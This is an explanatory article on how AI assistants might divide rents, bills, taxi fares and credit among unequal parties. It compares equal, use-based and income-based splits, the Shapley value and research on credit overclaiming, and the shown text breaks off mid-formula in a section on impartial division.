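# How an AI assistant should handle requests to divide shared resources among unequal parties

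## What a request to divide something contains

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude how to divide something they share, which may be a restaurant bill, the credit for a joint paper, a dead parent's furniture or the week's housework. Such a question is a division request, and its parties are everyone who will receive or bear a share. The parties are seldom in equal positions. One may earn more than the others or have done most of the work. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have proposed many rules for these cases, and the rules often conflict.

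Suppose three friends rent a holiday house for €1,200. Ana earns €2,000 a month and stays six nights, Ben earns €4,000 and stays four, and Cleo earns €6,000 and stays two. One of them asks an assistant to split the rent fairly.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | €400 | €400 | €400 |
| Split by nights | €600 | €400 | €200 |
| Split by income | €200 | €400 | €600 |

The arithmetic is easy. The friends stay twelve nights between them, so each night costs €100. Their monthly incomes add up to €12,000, so under the last split each pays a tenth of a month's earnings. Ben pays €400 under every split, but Ana's share can triple depending on the split, and Cleo's falls as Ana's rises. Every row is correct and has a reasonable case behind it. The only difficulty is choosing a criterion of fairness, which is a rule for deciding which facts about the three friends should set their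 shares.

### Parties, resources and differences

*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) formally describes problems like this one. It starts with a set of agents, a set of resources and the attributes of each. An outcome pairs agents with resources, and a fairness measure scores the outcome from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair). In the holiday house example, the agents are the friends, the resource is the rent, and the attributes are nights and income.

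A measure of this sort can be used to judge a division that somebody has already proposed, but the friends need a rule that produces one. For example, if the test is "nobody pays more than a quarter of a month's income", the equal split and the split by income both pass. Only the split by nights fails, because €600 is 30% of Ana's monthly income. So a user who asks for a split that everyone can afford has ruled out one row of the table but has not chosen between the other two.

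Even an equal split requires deciding what counts as one party. Mendez and Kampik give the example of Australia's Child Care Subsidy, which had a budget of 3.89 billion Australian dollars in the last quarter of 2024 for about 1.45 million children in about 1.02 million families. Splitting it equally by family would give each family about 1,275 dollars a month, while splitting it equally by child would give about 896 dollars a month for each child. Families with one child would prefer the first, and larger families the second. The holiday house has the same problem if Cleo brings her husband. The couple would pay €400 under an equal split if they count as one party and €600 if they count as two.

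Some parties may be absent from the conversation. If only Ana is typing, Ben and Cleo will bear shares of a cost that they have had no chance to discuss with the assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that serve one user but end up involving other people. It uses the term "non-user" for someone like Ben, who does not operate the assistant but is affected by its output or actions. It also points out that standard chat formats represent human input through a single "user" role. Three friends sharing one phone may therefore appear to the model as one person with inconsistent opinions.

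The resource can be a benefit, which people want more of, or a burden, which they want less of. Rent and chores are burdens; an inheritance is usually a benefit. Some resources are also indivisible. Rent can be split to the cent, but a piano or first place in a list of authors can't be. Somebody then goes without, unless the parties bring in money, take turns or find something else to trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry repeats Aristotle's example, in which there are fewer flutes than people who want to play them. Aristotle gives the flutes to the best players, a criterion that suits flutes but wouldn't help divide rent. A single request can also mix the types. The friends have a bill to share and bedrooms to assign, and whoever takes the box room might reasonably expect to pay less.

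The request also involves differences between the parties. Ana, Ben and Cleo differ in use (how much of the house each enjoys) and in means (how much money each has). They may also differ in contribution, if Ben spent two evenings finding the house and then drove everyone there, or in need, if Cleo uses a wheelchair and has to have the ground-floor room. Ana cares a lot about the balcony and Ben would hardly notice it, so they differ in taste. If the rental contract names only Ana, the owner can demand the full €1,200 from her, so the three also differ in their legal position.

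Need and means are easily confused, but an assistant that knows what people earn does not yet know what they need. Mendez and Kampik's model of the Australian subsidy contains what they call a need function, but its only input is family income. The subsidy rate is 90% for incomes up to $83,280, falls by one percentage point for every further $5,000, and reaches zero at $533,280. Two families with the same income have the same "need" under this formula, even if one has to pay far more for care.

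Legal entitlements and promises work differently from the other facts on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that what is "due" to someone can mean either what existing law, custom or past practice leads that person to expect, or what the person would get under an ideal principle such as equality, desert or need. These two meanings can conflict. If the friends agreed when they booked to split by nights, Ana's low income becomes a reason for her to ask the others to change the deal, rather than one fact to weigh among several. Some promises make comparison unnecessary. If John has already been promised the whole pie, we can say what he may claim without counting the other people at the table.

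### Why "equity" and "proportionality" mislead

A user may ask for an "equitable" split, but the word has at least three meanings. Psychologists use "equity" for shares that match what each person put in. In public policy it usually refers to shares that match what each person lacks, and Mendez and Kampik similarly count an outcome as equitable when every agent receives at least as much as that agent needs. In the mathematics of fair division, a division is equitable when all parties value their own shares equally highly. For the holiday house, the policy meaning suggests splitting the cost by income, with Ana paying €200. The psychologists' meaning suggests splitting it by nights, so that each friend pays in proportion to their use of the house, and Ana pays €600. The terms "by income" and "by nights" avoid the ambiguity of "equitable".

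"Proportional" is worse because it sounds exact. In ordinary speech, a proportional split gives shares in proportion to some quantity, so the word doesn't specify a split until someone names that quantity. Splitting by nights and splitting by income are both proportional, but they have opposite effects on Ana and Cleo.

In the technical literature, "proportionality" has a different meaning. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, give the standard definition, under which a division among *n* people is proportional if each of them receives at least 1/*n* of the total value, by that person's own valuation. "Fair-share guarantee" is a clearer name. In one of their test questions, four pirates share a treasure. One pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, which that pirate values at $73. This is a fair share in the technical sense because it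 is more than $59, a quarter of $236. How hard the pirate worked and how poor the pirate is play no part, and Han and colleagues say that notions based on need or merit fall outside the set they study. Need and merit also play no part in their stricter condition, envy-freeness, under which no party prefers another party's share to their own.

For a burden, the guarantee is instead that nobody bears more than 1/*n* of the total. If a euro counts the same for everyone, three people can split the €1,200 rent with nobody paying more than €400 only if each pays exactly €400. So a "proportional" split in the technical sense is the equal split, the one row of the table that ignores both nights and income. A user who asks for a proportional split almost certainly means one of the other two rows.

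### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

People care about how a split is decided as well as whether the figures are fair. Suppose Cleo consults an assistant alone, gets the split by nights and sends the others a payment request. In a second case, the three of them talk it over at breakfast and settle on the same 600/400/200. Ana pays €600 both times, but in the first case she can also complain that nobody asked her.

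Psychologists have studied this complaint for decades as procedural justice. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) summarises the central finding that people may judge identical outcomes fair or unfair depending on the process behind them. It distinguishes process control, a say over the evidence and the rules, from outcome control, the chance to appeal or change the result. It also reports a laboratory study in which 23 groups (71 people) divided goods with Spliddit, a website that runs fair-division algorithms. Explaining the algorithm's fairness properties did not by itself make people see its results as fairer, but letting the groups adjust the results together did. This is evidence only about perceived fairness, and a group can happily agree to a division that short-changes its quietest member.

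Philosophers also ask whether a fair procedure is enough to make the outcome fair. John Rawls distinguished several cases. If the person who cuts the cake has to take the last slice, the slices should come out equal, and we can check the result against a standard independent of the procedure. There is no such standard when the friends toss a coin for the balcony room. Neither had a better claim to it, so the result is fair only because the toss was. A procedure such as a criminal trial falls in between, because it is meant to reach a correct verdict but sometimes doesn't.

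A group that picks a procedure may also be picking a criterion. The cake rule, for example, looks neutral but favours equal parts. If Cleo divides the rent into three parts and pays whichever part the others leave her, her safest course is to make each part €400. The split then ignores the nights and the incomes, though no one has argued that it should.

### Adviser, mediator or agent

An assistant can have different roles in relation to the parties, and a good answer in one role may be a poor one in another. As an adviser, it works for one party, as when Ana asks privately what she should propose to the others. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, says that in a negotiation, a similar case, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. On that view, an assistant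 may help Ana argue for the split by income, but not by telling Ben something false.

A mediator works for all the parties at once. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that helps people prepare for a mediation session, and compares it with a human mediator in a quarrel between roommates. Yang and Nyarko (2026) went further in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, in which 344 people bargained in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one of two conditions, a language model then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Pairs adopted the proposal 87% of the time, and they reported greater satisfaction and fairness than pairs without this help.

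That figure is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about division than it may seem, because the proposals rarely changed the price. They added other terms, which the parties' own agreements had almost never contained, so they were mostly Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Once the house is booked, dividing the rent offers few such improvements. Ben or Cleo has to pay every euro that Ana saves, so a mediator who proposes one row of the table over another is asking somebody to pay more.

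As an agent, the assistant carries out the split by sending the payment requests, moving the money or filling in the chore calendar. A badly chosen criterion can then lead to a transfer that someone has to reverse. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, has general guidance for agents that applies here. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model should weigh completing the task against concerns such as minimising irreversible actions and avoiding bad surprises. The assistant's role can also change mid-conversation. Ana asks for advice, likes the answer and pastes it into the group chat as "what the AI thinks is fair". Advice written for her is now presented as a mediator's ruling, although the assistant never heard from the other two.

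What an assistant does in any of these roles depends on how it was trained and what instructions companies give it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large amount of mostly human text, including many arguments about bills and wills. For this reason, Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. In later training, the developer adjusts the model with example answers and ratings of its replies. Chen and colleagues note that this stage commonly reduces feedback to a single objective and does not represent several users with separate aims, which is poor preparation for mediating between them. Some developers also publish a document that describes the behaviour they intend, and train towards it. OpenAI's document contains a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults that developers and users can override.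 OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully match the document, partly because no training process can cover every situation. Finally, the operator, meaning the business that builds a product on the model, adds instructions. The maker of an expense-sharing app could tell the assistant to split every bill equally unless the users ask for something else. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude would generally comply because such an instruction plausibly has a legitimate business reason, and users might never learn that the app's maker had chosen the criterion.

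## Equal and proportional shares of a cost

Most groups that share a cost start from an equal split, with good reason. An assistant can work out €400 each from the rent and the number of friends, without learning what anyone earns, and anyone can check the answer by dividing the rent by three. The others probably expect an equal split, so it can prevent an argument. And if nobody knows of a relevant difference between the friends, nobody can justify charging one of them more.

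The point about private facts counts against splitting by income, because Ben would have to reveal his salary, but it hardly counts against splitting by nights, since everyone in the house knows when he slept there. Similarly, Ana can check €100 a night as easily as €400 a head, but to check a split by income she would have to ask for payslips. The friends can also all agree that 1,200 divided by 3 is 400 and still disagree about whether to split the cost equally.

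Quick agreement is useful, particularly when the sum is small and everyone wants to go home. Game theorists call an option a "focal point" when people settle on it because each expects the others to. But a group can also settle on an option because objecting is embarrassing. Ana would have to say she is short of money, and Cleo would have to bring up the number of nights. Both might prefer to pay and say nothing, so their silence is weak evidence that they think the split is fair.

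The economist Abba Lerner published a mathematical form of the argument from ignorance in 1944. As *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) summarises it, if we don't know who has which utility function (how much good each amount of money does a person), the best distribution of income is completely equal. Suppose two people share a total of *M*, and the first receives *x*. One has utility function *u* and the other has *v*, and each is equally likely to be the one with *u*. The expected total utility is then *W*(*x*) + *W*(*M* − *x*), where *W* is the average of *u* and *v*. If each extra euro does a person less good than the one before, this sum is highest when *x* is half of *M*.

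The most controversial assumption is that every matching of people to utility functions is equally likely. It fails if there is any sign that losing €400 would hurt Ana more than Cleo. Lerner's theorem also equalises what people end up with, whereas an equal split of a bill equalises what they pay. The friends have €10,800 a month between them after the rent, so leaving each with €3,600 would require Cleo to pay €2,400, Ben to pay €400 and Ana to receive €1,600. Very few people would want a holiday booking to redistribute their incomes like this. Not knowing the friends' utility functions therefore supports equal payments only if their incomes are unknown too.

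Gosepath's *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality* defends a looser version, in which everyone should have an equal share unless certain types of relevant reason justify a difference. Gosepath is writing about public distribution, but the idea carries over to friends fairly well. It makes equality the starting point and leaves open which reasons are relevant, which is what Ana and Cleo would disagree about. Critics have asked why a university that knows nothing about its applicants should give them all equal grants when it could read their applications. An assistant is usually in the university's position, because it has time to ask a single question ("Did you all stay the same number of nights?") that would get the missing information. The default works best for something like a round of coffees, where asking would be more trouble than the answer could save.

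### Equal per what?

Every row of the holiday-house table splits the cost equally by some unit. The friends pay €400 per person in the first row, €100 per night in the second and ten cents per euro earned in the third. "Let's just split it equally" could therefore describe any of these splits, although most people who say it mean per person.

Even counting people can be awkward. When Cleo brought her husband, the couple owed either €400 or €600, and splitting by nights gives a third figure. If he stays the same two nights as Cleo, there are fourteen person-nights at about €86 each, so the couple pays €343, the same as Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes a broader disagreement about units, in which philosophers who want equal shares for everyone differ over whether to equalise resources, opportunities, welfare or something else.

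People also tend to equalise whatever they happen to be dividing. Exley and Kessler (2020), in *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, gave subjects a task involving two other participants, who held small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents. The subject had to take 80 cents from the pair, either all in small tokens or all in large ones. In one case, the first participant had 140 small and 70 large tokens and the second had 100 small and 90 large, so each had $2.80. Taking 40 cents from each would have kept their totals equal. Evening out the small tokens instead meant taking 60 from the first participant and 20 from the second, which left the second 40 cents ahead. Evening out the large tokens left the first 40 cents ahead. Across the various starting amounts, subjects chose this narrower equality over equal totals in 28% to 48% of decisions. Housemates do much the same when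 they split the rent equally in three and forget that one of them has been buying all the food.

The unit also affects how fair a finished division looks. In *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*, Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2022) asked 200 people about a bonus for two students. Brian earned 50 cents a point and Max earned a dollar a point. Brian received 25 points and Max 15, which came to $12.50 and $15. Participants who saw the dollar amounts thought the bonus unfair to Brian, and those who saw the points thought it unfair to Max. In a second study, with 813 people, telling participants the conversion reduced the effect but did not remove it. An assistant that reports only "€400 each" may therefore make the equal split look fairer than if it also said that Ana is paying 20% of a month's income.

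### When an equal split raises the bill

Equal shares have a different drawback when people can still change how much they consume. If six people split a restaurant bill equally, someone who orders a €12 dessert pays €2 for it and the other five pay the remaining €10. *The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe, 2004) tested whether diners order more when they split the bill this way.

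The researchers recruited students at the Technion, a university in Israel, for lunch at a restaurant near campus. Each table had three men and three women, and the researchers tried not to seat acquaintances together. Every diner received 80 shekels, then about $20. The diners spent ten minutes silently filling out a questionnaire about their emotions, whose real purpose was to stop them from coordinating. They wrote down their orders separately and learned from their instruction sheets how they would pay.

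| Each diner paid | Number of diners | Average cost of a meal (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| For their own meal | 24 | 37.3 |
| A sixth of the table's bill | 24 | 50.9 |
| A sixth of their own meal | 12 | 57.4 |
| Nothing | 12 | 82.3 |

Meals cost 36% more under the equal split than when diners paid for themselves. The third row helps to explain why. Like those who split the bill, these diners paid a sixth of the price of an extra dish, but the experimenters covered the rest, so ordering more did not hurt anyone at the table. If diners in the equal split had been holding back out of consideration for the others, those in the third row should have ordered more. They ordered somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only twelve diners the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Of the 24 diners whom the researchers asked before revealing the payment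 rule, 19 preferred to pay individually.

The same researchers got a different result in a laboratory. Students from the same university chose how many units to "produce". Each unit cost 10 and returned less than the one before. Three units each was best for the group, while a selfish student who paid only a sixth of the cost would choose five. Students who split the costs equally chose 3.42 on average, close to the 3.17 chosen by those who paid their own costs in full. Those who paid a sixth of their own cost, with nobody else paying the rest, chose 4.67. So students held back when their choices raised other students' costs. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar task may have confused them, or that they guessed the experiment was about fairness. The restaurant experiment seems a better guide to how people split restaurant bills, at least among strangers.

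Friends, however, will eat together again, so someone who always orders the most expensive dish can expect complaints. Gneezy and colleagues also point out that paying individually has drawbacks, including the arithmetic and the risk of looking stingy. For these reasons, an equal split among friends may be sensible. But the custom can persist where these reasons don't apply, and someone at a conference dinner may feel unable to ask for a separate bill even though they'll never see the other diners again.

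This matters most for rules that a group adopts in advance. When somebody photographs a restaurant bill and asks an assistant to split it, the food is already eaten. No split can make the meal cheaper, but it can still be unfair to the person who only had soup. The rent for a house that the friends have already booked is also fixed, but their spending on groceries and heating can still change. Splitting those costs by income doesn't solve the problem. Ana earns a sixth of the friends' combined income, so she would pay only a sixth of the price of anything she added to the shopping, just like a diner at a table of six that splits the bill equally.

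### Paying by use

A split by use removes the temptation, because people pay for what they take. One argument for it is that people who enjoy more should pay more, and another is that people should cover the costs they cause. Both lead to the same split for a steak, but they may not for the holiday house. If the owner lets the house only by the week, the rent doesn't change when Cleo leaves early or Ana stays extra nights. The case for splitting by nights then depends entirely on enjoyment, which nights measure only roughly. Cleo might have left because of work, after having a room available all week.

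Breaking the bill up often helps. Suppose €150 of the €1,200 is a cleaning fee, which doesn't depend on how long anyone stays. The friends could pay €50 each towards the cleaning and share the other €1,050 at €87.50 a night. Ana would pay €575, Ben €400 and Cleo €225. Ana pays €25 less than she would under the simple split by nights, and each part of the bill is divided by a criterion that fits it.

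### Paying by income

The equal split takes 20% of Ana's monthly income, 10% of Ben's and 6.7% of Cleo's. Supporters of the split by income say that fairness requires an equal sacrifice, so Cleo should pay more. They argue that €400 is a greater sacrifice for Ana, who may have to give up something she needs, than for Cleo, who would barely notice.

How much more the richer friends should pay depends on how quickly an extra euro becomes less valuable to people as their income rises. If utility is the logarithm of income, paying *p* out of an income *y* lowers a person's utility by −ln(1 − *p*/*y*), which depends only on the fraction *p*/*y*. Equal sacrifice then means equal percentages, and the friends pay €200, €400 and €600. If utility flattens faster, as it does with the function −1/*y*, equal sacrifice requires about €92 from Ana, €351 from Ben and €757 from Cleo. No one can measure the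 friends' utility well enough to choose between these. The argument supports charging Cleo more than Ana, but convenience is a large part of the reason for charging each friend 10%.

Real schemes also depart from strict proportion. In Mendez and Kampik's model of the Australian child care subsidy, care costs $420 a week and each family pays the part that the subsidy doesn't cover. A family earning $83,280 a year pays $60 a week, or 3.7% of its income, and one earning $283,280 pays $220 a week, or 4.0%. The percentage stays near 4 until families earn too much to receive the subsidy, and then falls because no family pays more than the full price. Friends could use a similar ceiling, so that Cleo never pays more than the trip would have cost her alone.

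Privacy is the most practical objection. Even people who live together may have only a vague idea of each other's finances. In Fidelity's *2026 Couples and Money Study* (2026), a survey of 3,193 American adults in long-term relationships, 68% had not fully known their partner's finances until they moved in together. Telling only the assistant what each person earns would not help much, because the shares reveal the incomes. Ana knows that she earns €2,000 and pays €200, so when she sees that Cleo pays €600, she can work out that Cleo earns €6,000.

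Income may also be the wrong measure. Ana could be a trainee who owns a flat outright, and Cleo could be supporting two children and repaying a loan. It might be fairer to divide the cost in proportion to what each has left after unavoidable expenses, but the friends would have to disclose even more and agree on which expenses are unavoidable.

Whether a split by income is fair can also depend on why Ana earns less. If she cut her hours to have more free time, the split makes Ben and Cleo pay for part of that choice. If she is looking after a sick parent, most people would find the same split fairer. An assistant can rarely tell which reason applies, and asking would turn a question about rent into an inquiry into Ana's life.

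The most basic objection is that friends have no claim on each other's pay. A government may tax Cleo to help people who earn less, but a friend has no such right. Cleo would be generous to give Ana a discount, but she doesn't owe her one. This seems right for a trip that all three wanted equally. It is less convincing if Cleo insisted on the €1,200 house when Ana would have been happy with one for €600. Ana could then reasonably offer a third of €600. That is €200, the same amount she would pay if they split the cost by income, and no one has to disclose a salary to work it out.

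Wording can make a division easier to accept. Evers and colleagues found that people supported income-based fines more when the description presented them as taking the same amount of time from everyone. People will probably accept "a tenth of a month's pay each" more readily than "€200, €400 and €600". Giving only the first version is partly persuasion, so an assistant should also give the amounts.

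### Couples with unequal pay

Most of these objections are weaker for couples. Partners usually have some idea of each other's income, and one may earn less because of a decision they made together, such as moving for the other's job. If one earns €3,000 a month and the other €1,500, splitting a €1,200 rent equally leaves them with €2,400 and €900. Splitting it in proportion to income leaves them with €2,200 and €1,100, so the higher earner still has twice as much to spend. They would have to pool their incomes to have the same amount left, €1,650 each.

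YouGov's *What is the fairest way for couples to split household bills* found that 48% of the British public thought bills should depend on what each partner earns, and 37% thought they should be split 50-50. The answers were almost identical among the 1,254 respondents in couples who lived together and both worked. But 46% of these working couples split their bills equally, and 38% split them by income. Some of that gap is harmless, because many partners earn similar amounts, which makes the two splits nearly the same. Among couples with a moderate or large difference in pay, 49% split by income and 33% split equally. Even where one partner earned "a lot" more, a quarter still split their bills equally.

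In an American survey by Fidelity, 58% said that they and their partner did not contribute equally to household finances, and 23% said the imbalance affected the relationship. These figures don't show whether the unequal contributions followed income. In an NBC DFW report, a financial planner advises young couples to seriously consider splitting costs by income, while a psychologist doubts that one answer could be fair for every couple.

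Gender also affects how couples split costs, though neither criterion would justify this. Kim, Garbinsky and Johnson (2024), in *Sharing Expenses with Separate Bank Accounts*, surveyed 334 people and found that 51.2% of couples split shared expenses equally when the woman earned more, compared with 27.4% when the man did. Women preferred splitting by income whoever earned more. Men who earned less expected to feel guilty about paying less, but their preference for equal shares weakened when they had an easy justification, such as using the shared car less often or needing a loan to pay half. When such a man tells an assistant that he wants to pay half, he may think half is fair, or he may only be ashamed to suggest anything else. An assistant could mention splitting by income without pushing it, and should do so just as readily when the woman earns more.

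### Sharing a taxi

When a journey or service would cost each party a different amount alone, they can share the bill in another way. Ana, Ben and Cleo take one taxi from the airport to their homes, which lie along the same road. Riding alone would cost Ana €12, Ben €24 and Cleo €42. The shared ride also costs €42, because the taxi has to go as far as Cleo's home.

An equal split charges each of them €14, so Ana pays €2 more than she would have paid alone. CoopGT's *Shapley Value*, part of the documentation for a software package on cooperative games, describes the same problem with a similar taxi ride. Ana and Ben also overpay as a pair, because they pay €28 together and could have shared a taxi without Cleo for €24.

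Under the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, each person pays the average of what they add to the cost over all the orders in which the group could form. The amount a person adds can change with the order. If Ana joins first, she adds €12. If Ben joins next, he raises the fare from €12 to €24, and Cleo adds the last €18.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cleo adds |
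|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | €12 | €12 | €18 |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | €12 | €0 | €30 |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | €0 | €24 | €18 |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | €0 | €24 | €18 |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | €0 | €0 | €42 |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | €0 | €0 | €42 |
| Average | €4 | €10 | €28 |

An easier way to get the same figures is to split the cost of each leg equally among the friends still in the taxi. All three ride the first €12, so they pay €4 each. Ben and Cleo ride the next €12 and pay €6 each, and Cleo pays the last €18 alone. Amano, Igarashi and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fair Ride Allocation on a Line* that this method always gives the Shapley value when the destinations lie along one line. In any order of joining, the first of a leg's riders to join pays for that leg. Each of them is first in the same number of orders, so on average they share the cost equally.

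Dividing the fare in proportion to the solo fares is another natural idea. It also leaves everyone better off than riding alone.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding alone | €12.00 | €24.00 | €42.00 |
| Equal split | €14.00 | €14.00 | €14.00 |
| In proportion to solo fares | €6.46 | €12.92 | €22.62 |
| Shapley value | €4.00 | €10.00 | €28.00 |

However, the proportional split is odd because Cleo pays less than Ana towards the first €24 of the fare, even though Ana gets out halfway through that stretch. Cleo is alone in the taxi for the last €18, and if she covers that leg, only €4.62 of her €22.62 goes towards the first €24. Under the Shapley value, Ana pays €4 towards the first €24, and Ben and Cleo pay €10 each.

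The fair-division website Spliddit uses the Shapley value in its cab fare tool, as Carnegie Mellon University reported when the tool launched. The easy method stops working if Ben lives off the main road and the taxi has to make a detour. An assistant then needs the fare for every possible group of riders: seven fares for three people and 1,023 for ten.

The Shapley value also takes the group as given. Amano and colleagues describe two taxis, each carrying four people whose stops cost 12, 24, 36 and 40 to reach. Under the Shapley value, the riders in each taxi pay 3, 7, 13 and 17, and the two fares total 80. Putting the four nearest riders in one taxi and the four farthest in the other cuts the total to 64. But the two people going to the second stop would each pay 9 instead of 7, because they would no longer share the early legs with riders going farther. They would have good reason to refuse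 unless the others made up the difference.

### Which properties single out the Shapley value

CoopGT lists four properties and states that exactly one way of dividing the cost has them all. One of the properties, efficiency, means that the shares add up to the bill. Nobody is likely to dispute that requirement, but the other three are more open to argument.

Symmetry requires two people to pay the same if they would add the same cost to any group they joined. If Ben and Cleo lived at the same address, they'd pay the same fare. Only their effects on cost count, so Ben's lower income can't make a difference. Anyone who accepts the argument for equal sacrifice will reject symmetry in this form.

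Under the null player property, anyone who never adds to the cost pays nothing. Lin, who also explains the Shapley value with a cab fare, gives the example of a host who comes out to say goodbye and obviously owes nothing. The answer is less obvious for a friend who spends a night on the sofa of the holiday house and would never have rented a house alone. He adds nothing to the rent, but Ana might still think he should pay something for a place to sleep.

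Additivity means that dividing two bills separately gives the same totals as dividing them together. It is the least intuitive property, but it has a good practical argument behind it. Suppose the friends take a second €42 taxi, to a restaurant, and each would also have paid €42 to go alone. If they divide each fare in proportion to the solo fares, Ana pays €6.46 for the first ride and €14 for the second, or €20.46 in all. If an app adds the rides together first, her solo fares come to €54 out of €204 and she pays €22.24. It's hard to see why she should pay more because of when the app settles up. But additivity also rules out some sensible arrangements, such as a promise that nobody will spend more than a tenth of a month's income on the whole trip, because the friends can only keep that promise by looking at all the bills together.

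People also disagree about which figures should go into the calculation. *Worked Examples of Shapley Values* describes a factory owner and ten workers, each of whom produces $500 of profit at the factory. The Shapley value gives a worker $255 if they could make $10 alone and $300 if they could make $100 alone, although the work at the factory is the same. The same issue arises with taxi fares. Suppose Cleo could have taken a train home for €20. The shared taxi is still the cheapest way to get all three home, by €2, but under the Shapley value Ana now pays €6, Ben €17 and Cleo €19. Ben pays €7 more because of a train that nobody took. Whether someone accepts this depends on whether they think good alternatives should strengthen a person's position or that people should pay for the road they travelled.

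For the holiday house, the answer depends on how the owner charges. If the owner charges €200 for each night that anyone stays, and the friends all arrived on the first day, they can split each night's price among those present. Ana then pays about €733, Ben €333 and Cleo €133, which is more than Ana would pay under the ordinary split by nights. If the owner lets the house only by the week, any one of them staying alone would have had to pay the full €1,200, so the Shapley value is €400 each.

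## Shares of credit for joint work

Dividing a taxi fare by the Shapley value is easy because anyone can find out what each ride would have cost. Such figures are rarely available for joint work. Suppose Ana and Ben run a cake stall at a street market. She bakes for eight hours, he sells for four, and they make €100 after costs. A split by hours gives Ana €67 and Ben €33, but hours measure effort, so a slow baker would earn more than a quick one for the same cakes. Sales can't determine the split either, because Ana baked every cake Ben sold, and the stall would have failed if either of them had not taken part.

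Some of the work also produces nothing that can be counted. Ben may have talked the organiser into giving them a corner pitch, and Ana may have spent an evening working out that the lemon cake loses money. Everyone in the holiday house could see which nights Cleo slept there, but only Ana and Ben know what they did for the stall, and both have a financial stake in the answer.

### When the figures are guesses

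Suppose Ana alone would have made €40 and Ben alone would have made €20. Ana adds €40 if she comes first and €80 if she joins Ben, so her Shapley value is the average, €60. Ben adds €20 or €60, so his is €40. For two people, this gives each what they would have made alone plus half of the extra they made by working together, which here is €40.

But nobody ran the stall alone that day, so both solo figures are guesses. Ana's share is €50 plus half the difference between her solo figure and Ben's.

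| Ana alone | Ben alone | Ana's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | €20 | €60 | €40 |
| €60 | €40 | €60 | €40 |
| €60 | €20 | €70 | €30 |
| €30 | €30 | €50 | €50 |
| €0 | €0 | €50 | €50 |

Each €1 error in a guess about what one of them would have made alone shifts 50 cents from one share to the other, although the errors cancel out if both guesses are too high or too low by the same amount. If Ana would have made between €30 and €50 alone, and Ben between €10 and €30, her share could be anything from €50 to €70. An assistant that replies "€60 and €40" has calculated correctly but hidden most of the uncertainty. It should give the range and say which guesses it depends on.

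The bottom row is also awkward, because if neither could have earned anything alone, the Shapley value splits the money equally and gives Ana no credit for her extra four hours. As with the taxi, the number of figures needed grows quickly with the size of the group, and here almost all of them are guesses.

### Claims that add up to more than 100%

If the assistant instead asks people how much they did, their claims may add up to more than the whole. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples about 20 household activities. For each activity, each spouse marked on a line how responsibility was divided between them. On 16 of the 20, the two spouses' claims added up to more than the whole. These included causing arguments, so vanity can't be the full explanation. Ross and Sicoly thought that people remember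 their own actions more easily, and the spouses did give more examples of their own contributions than of their partner's.

Schroeder, Caruso and Epley found in *Many hands make overlooked work* that groups overclaim credit more as they get larger. They asked students what share of the team's work each had done, and the claims added up to more than 140% in some teams of eight or more, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40*. The health website The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pattern also appeared among academic authors and in two experiments that varied group size.

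Claims of credit can add up to more than 100% without anyone lying. Suppose everyone does the same amount of work and remembers all of their own but only two thirds of each colleague's. In a pair, each person claims 60%, for a total of 120%. In a team of eight, each claims about 17.6% instead of 12.5%, for a total of 141%. The total is higher in the larger team because each person has more colleagues whose work they partly forget.

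An assistant could scale the claims down until they add up to 100%. This works if everybody exaggerates equally, but otherwise it moves money from modest people to bold ones. If Ana and Ben each claim 60%, scaling gives them half each, but if Ben claims 80% instead, he gets 57%. Modesty may not be evenly spread. Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023) cite studies in which women evaluate themselves less favourably than men do.

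Asking people about others' contributions before their own seems more promising. The students claimed less when they first estimated what the others had done, or even just listed their teammates' names. In another experiment, which Cosmos describes, people recalled working in a large or a small group. Group size no longer made a difference when they thought about their colleagues' contributions first.

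However, *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) reports four experiments in which this correction left major contributors less satisfied, and less interested in working together again, than minor contributors. After listing everything Ben did, Ana may estimate her share more accurately but enjoy the partnership less.

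### A rule that ignores what people say about themselves

*Impartial division of a dollar* (De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) proposes a method in which each person reports only how the others' shares should compare with one another, and nobody's report affects their own share. If some division is consistent with every report, the group gets that division.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and their friend Dev win €1,000 for a short film. Ana privately reports that Ben, Cleo and Dev deserve money in the ratio 3:2:1. The other reports fit the same picture, in which all four deserve 4:3:2:1. The simplest version of the rule runs in four rounds. In the first, it sets Ana's opinion aside and lets her take whatever the others leave. Ben's share is then

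1 / (1 + Ana/Ben + Cleo/Ben + Dev/Ben)

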